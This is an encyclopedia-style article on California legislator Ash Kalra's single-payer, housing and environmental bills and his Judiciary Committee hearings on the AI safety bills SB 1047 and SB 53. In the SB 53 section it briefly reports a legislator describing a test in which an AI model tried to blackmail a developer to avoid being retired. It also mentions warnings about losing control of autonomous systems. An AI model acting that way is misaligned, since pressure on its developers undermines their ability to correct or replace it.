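AB 1400 had to pass the Assembly by 31 January 2022. According to the University of San Diego's *AB 1400, the California Guaranteed Health Care for All Act, Pulled*, insurers, hospitals, doctors and business groups opposed it, arguing among other things that it would worsen patients' health and eliminate jobs. In *Strong Opposition Stops Single-Payer Health Care Bill, 2 Other Job Killers* (2022), the California Chamber of Commerce attacked the "huge taxes".

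Kalra withdrew the bill on the last day, minutes before it was due to come up. CapRadio reported that he told the state Democratic Party's Progressive Caucus that the bill would probably have lost by "double digits or more" and that a heavy defeat would make it harder to bring back.

In *Nurses condemn California Assembly for 'giving up' on bill*, the California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, accused Kalra of "providing cover" for members who would otherwise have had to say where they stood. Then-Speaker Anthony Rendon also said he was deeply disappointed that Kalra did not want a vote.

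Both sides had a reasonable case. A recorded defeat would have shown voters and activists which members to press, in a year when every Assembly seat was up for election. But it could also have committed wavering members to a "no" that would be hard to reverse. Kalra's caution did not help the next two attempts, neither of which got as far as AB 1400.

In 2024 he tried again with AB 2200, which left the taxes to later legislation, according to the Assembly Health Committee's *Agenda* (2024). That committee approved the bill by nine votes to four, according to FastDemocracy's *Guaranteed Health Care for All* (2024). On 16 May the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it, ending its chances for the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Single payer healthcare meets its fate again* (2024) reported that the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, who had been a co-author of AB 1400, cited the state's budget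 deficit and the duty to balance the budget. The article put CalCare's annual cost at $392 billion. Kalra said he had been confident of winning on the Assembly floor. The deficit was a weaker reason to stop the bill than it first appears, because AB 2200 would not have started CalCare until the state had secured the money. Still, passing it would have committed legislators to a plan with no agreed way to pay for it.

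AB 1900 followed in February 2026, with 25 legislators as authors or co-authors. It died that April without a hearing, because Assembly leaders never sent it to the health committee. A spokesperson for the current Speaker, Robert Rivas, told CALÓ News that single-payer was a powerful idea but "under Trump, it's impossible". The spokesperson said Democrats were focusing on federal health cuts. Kalra replied that they could do both, since single-payer would take years to set up.

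Rivas's objection is serious because federal money paid for about $212 billion of California's health care in 2022, and CalCare cannot work without it. But a later president could approve the transfer, and passing the framework early would give the state time to prepare. This time the California Nurses Association blamed the Assembly as a whole, and in *Nurses condemn California Assembly’s failure to advance CalCare* it thanked Kalra and the other legislators who had put their names to the bill. Kalra told CALÓ News that he would keep introducing similar bills as long as he is in the legislature.

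### Evictions, housing and the environment

A California tenant facing an eviction lawsuit must file a response with the court by a deadline or risk losing the home by default, without a judge considering any defence. Kalra's AB 2347, passed in 2024, extended the deadline from five court days to ten. According to his biography, the change gives tenants "a meaningful amount of time" to exercise their rights. The extra days matter most to tenants who need to find a lawyer or work out which form to file.

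Landlords object that delay costs them money. Five more court days usually add a calendar week, which means about $580 more in unpaid rent if the rent is $2,500 a month and the tenant pays nothing. A small landlord with a mortgage may struggle to cover that, and a tenant with no defence gets the same extra week as one with a good defence. But a landlord can seek the unpaid rent later, though collecting it is often difficult, while a tenant who loses a home by default may not be able to get it back.

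AB 2347 was one of several housing bills Kalra carried that year. AB 2926 lets buyers who would keep a property affordable bid for it, and AB 3122 gives developers more flexibility to change the size of a project. He also obtained $2 million in the state budget for a San José programme that covers gaps in low-income tenants' rent. He says it has prevented more than 100 evictions.

According to Kalra's biography, he was also the first state lawmaker to commit California to protecting 30% of its land and coastal waters by 2030, through AB 3030. But the bill died in the Senate in August 2020, and Governor Gavin Newsom adopted the goal by executive order that October. Kalra's later bill, AB 2278, requires the state to report on its progress. His other environmental bills include AB 454, which kept protections for migratory birds in California after the first Trump administration weakened federal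 rules, and AB 1162, which restricts small plastic toiletry bottles in hotels. AB 2208 phases out fluorescent bulbs, and AB 948 created a conservation programme for Coyote Valley, on the southern edge of San José.

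## Chairing the Judiciary Committee and hearing the AI safety bills

Speaker Robert Rivas appointed Kalra chair of the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 21 November 2023, to succeed Brian Maienschein. The position has given Kalra a say in hundreds of bills written by other legislators. By then he had served on the committee for seven years and chaired Labor and Employment for five, according to his office's announcement, *Assemblymember Kalra Named Chair of Judiciary Committee*. He had earlier chaired the Aging and Long-Term Care Committee, and he belongs to the legislature's Progressive Caucus. In the announcement he spoke of protecting civil rights, the legal system and consumers. He did not mention AI, but an AI bill became one of the most disputed he heard in his first year as chair.

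### What the committee and its chair do

The committee reviews bills on family law, the Civil Code, the rules of evidence and torts, which are wrongs that a victim can sue over. It does not handle criminal procedure, so the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *2025 Bill Summary* (2025) omits AB 1071, Kalra's 2025 bill on the Racial Justice Act. The summary includes AB 692, his bill on stay-or-pay contracts, and seven of his other bills.

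The committee received 306 bills in 2025. By November, 157 had become law or, if they were resolutions, been adopted, and the governor had vetoed 17. One had failed in the committee, and 18 were still pending there. The committee received 513 bills in the previous two-year session, or about 257 a year, according to its *2023–2024 Bill Summary*.

The committee rarely votes a bill down, so it influences bills mainly through amendments. Its lawyers work these out with a bill's author before the hearing, where the author usually agrees to them in public. The chair also schedules the hearings, and a bill that never gets one dies. SB 84, Senator Niello's proposal on disability-access lawsuits, was among the 306 bills and died in 2026 without a hearing.

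Kalra opens hearings by reading out the rules. Each side gets two main witnesses, who have about two minutes each, and everyone else may give only a name, an organisation and a position. He set these limits at the hearing on 1 July 2025, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), and again on 9 June 2026, in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026). So even a complicated bill gets only about eight minutes of prepared testimony from outside witnesses, though members' questions can take much longer.

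Twelve of the 2025 bills had titles about AI, chatbots, deepfakes or automated decisions, and at least four others dealt with pricing algorithms. One of the twelve, AB 316, became law. It stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The governor vetoed another, SB 11, which would have required sellers of digital-replica tools to warn users about misuse. Kalra's earlier bill, AB 2602, dealt with digital replicas in performers' contracts.

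### SB 1047 and the argument over liability

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, covered frontier models (the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models) that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, assess whether it could cause a catastrophe, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules, so the bill needed a hearing in the Judiciary Committee, which handles civil liability.

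The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written two weeks before Kalra's hearing, sets out the bill's terms. The bill required developers to guard against "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that, without human direction, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A court could also order the developer to delete the model.

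Wiener had promised to keep working on the enforcement and whistleblower sections. On 2 July 2024 he told Kalra's committee that he accepted its amendments. They revised the whistleblower protections, restructured the enforcement section and made technical changes left over from the privacy committee. The California Chamber of Commerce was still studying the amendments but did not expect them to resolve its objections.

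Laura Bennett, speaking for the Chamber, argued that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could use their models to do certain kinds of harm. She compared this to making an engine designer certify that no one would ever build a dangerous car around the engine, according to CalMatters' transcript. Wiener replied that the bill didn't require a guarantee, only that developers test for very large risks and take steps to reduce any they found. He thought the comparison helped his case, since manufacturers must design engines safely even though a driver is responsible for a deliberate crash.

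The June text supports Wiener on this point. It required "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. But a developer could not be sure in advance what a court would consider reasonable, especially when the tests were new. Bennett could have made her case about legal risk without claiming that the bill demanded a guarantee.

Wiener also argued that developers already faced much wider liability under ordinary tort law, which let anyone harmed by an AI model, even a small one, try to sue its developer. Under SB 1047, only the attorney general could sue. Joe Patterson, a Republican member, asked why the state needed the new power if people could already sue. Wiener answered that the bill would define what developers had to do beforehand, making disasters and lawsuits less likely.

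Patterson had earlier worried that the penalties might be too heavy, and Wiener had told him that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill was broader than Wiener described. Consumer Watchdog, which supported SB 1047, reported that until legislators amended it in August, the bill allowed the attorney general to sue for negligence before any catastrophe occurred.

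### Whether to wait for better evidence

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thought it was too early for a law. He pointed out that nobody regulated cars in 1900, and he thought the bill used hypothetical tests to regulate hypothetical risks. He wanted the state to fund a research institute that would study how models work and publish credible safety tests. He expected competition and public pressure to then push companies to do well on the tests, and legislators could make the tests compulsory if companies refused.

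Stoica also worried about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He predicted that if the bill discouraged Californians from building them, everyone would be using foreign ones within a year, probably from China, and that researchers would leave. On the second point, Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving to Miami.

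Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research institute whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill. He did not trust companies to keep their promises without legal incentives, citing Meta's decision to disband its responsible AI team and the departure of safety staff from OpenAI. He also thought governments had waited too long to deal with social media. Wiener made a similar point about cars, saying that huge numbers of people had died by the time safety regulation arrived in the 1960s.

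Stoica's plan would work well if tests reveal dangerous abilities long before they do any damage, but badly if the first convincing evidence is a disaster. Damon Connolly, a Democratic member, asked him directly, "do we wait for a catastrophe before regulating for safety?" Neither side could show the committee which outcome was more likely. The bill's supporters thought a basic duty to test was cheap enough to impose anyway, while its opponents thought the attached liability would drive away useful research.

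### Kalra's questions and his verdict

Kalra raised two points with Wiener before the debate opened to other members. He first addressed the claim that the bill would put an "untenable" risk on developers. He said he understood that many companies had already voluntarily committed to measures like those in the bill, and that some had even stricter internal standards. Wiener agreed, saying that the large laboratories had promised safety evaluations at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and had published policies on how they would carry them out.

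This is a good answer to anyone who says the tests are impossible or ruinously expensive, but it is less useful against Bennett's objection about lawsuits, because a company can drop a voluntary promise without paying a fine. Connolly, not Kalra, asked how anyone could be confident that companies would keep their word.

His second question was about a developer's liability after it released a model as open source. Wiener said that such a developer could already be sued, but that he had changed the bill in two ways after hearing from open-source programmers. Developers would not need to be able to shut down copies no longer in their possession. And if someone else retrained a model heavily enough, the law would treat the result as a new model, for which the original developer was not responsible. The June text set that threshold at 3 × 10^25 computing operations, just under a third of the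 10^26 that brought a model under the bill.

Several members had been running between committees that morning, so Kalra asked whether anyone would move the bill. When someone did, he seconded the motion. Before the vote he praised a six-page letter Wiener had written in reply to critics. He noted that he represented San Jose and Wiener represented San Francisco, and that the innovation was happening in and between those cities. "None of us want to stifle that", he said, adding that the bill "strikes the appropriate balance".

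Kalra clearly did more than keep the hearing moving. The next bill that morning, SB 42, concerned CARE Court, a programme that lets relatives and others ask a court to arrange treatment for someone with a severe mental illness. The bill would have let judges keep the person who filed the request informed about the case. Disability Rights California objected that this could violate patients' privacy, and Kalra recalled that he had opposed CARE Court itself. He still gave the bill a normal hearing after its author accepted the committee's amendments, and the Assembly passed a later version 75–0, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2024). He expressed no comparable reservation about SB 1047.

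His comments on AI were all practical, however. He thought that the largest developers could reasonably test for catastrophic risks, and that a law requiring them to do so need not damage the industry his district depends on. He did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was, or which kind worried him. The privacy committee's analysis had quoted a warning from AI company employees about losing control of autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". Kalra did not endorse or question that warning, and a legislator could have supported the bill solely to prevent cyberattacks.

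The committee approved SB 1047 9–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). In August legislators softened the bill further by removing the threat of perjury charges over safety reports and requiring developers to take "reasonable care", Consumer Watchdog reported. Kalra voted for the bill on the Assembly floor, where it passed 48–16, according to FastDemocracy (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that he was concerned about which models it covered. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, he agreed that the state needed safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. Stoica had similarly called for better evidence, although he had doubted that the state needed a law at all. Newsom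 then set up a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models. The group reported in June 2025.

### SB 53, from whistleblowers to a safety law

Wiener returned to the committee on 1 July 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53. At that stage it had two parts: protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. SB 1047 had also included CalCompute. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, argued for the cluster by comparing Stanford University's 300 specialised AI chips with Microsoft's 1.8 million.

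The whistleblower provisions filled a gap in state law. California already protected employees who reported that their employer was breaking the law, but few laws applied to the most serious AI risks. If an engineer found during testing that an unreleased model could help people make a biological weapon, and no law forbade the company to build such a model, she would have no violation to report, and her employer could punish her for speaking out. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the committee that SB 53 would protect people who reported the danger itself.

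No one testified against the bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee and also sat on Kalra's, supported it but thought it protected too few reports. She asked why a risk had to threaten a hundred lives before an employee could safely report it, and noted that Kalra's staff explained in the committee analysis why the definitions might need to be broader. She also described a test in which a model tried to blackmail a developer to avoid being retired.

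Kalra thanked her for raising the analysis and agreed that the whistleblower section could use "some fine tuning", but did not say what he would change. He also said that Wiener's work with Newsom's administration would strengthen the bill, and that he hoped the governor would sign it. The committee approved the bill 12–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), with Republicans among those in favour.

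Most of what made SB 53 a safety law came later. Over the summer, Wiener used the expert group's report to add duties for AI developers, then narrowed them to address opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the final text. The table compares that text with the version of SB 1047 that went to Kalra's committee.

| | SB 1047 in June 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
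|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties limited to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Write a safety protocol, be able to shut models down, assess risks before release | Publish a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents to the state |
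| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2028 | Not required |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not directly forbidden |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost, excluding labour, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

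SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $200 million to develop, excluding labour. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. The larger change is in developers' duties, because SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a company had taken enough care, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their own safety rules, follow them and avoid misleading the public about them. A company can comply with SB 53 even if its rules are weak, but outsiders can see how weak they are.

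Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

After Kalra's hearing, the threshold in the whistleblower section fell from the hundred deaths that Bauer-Kahan had criticised to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But contractors lost their protection, and the final law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably protect an engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities but not a colleague in another department who happened to see her results, though another law might protect him.

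Kalra voted for the final bill on 12 September, when the Assembly passed it 59–7, as FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.
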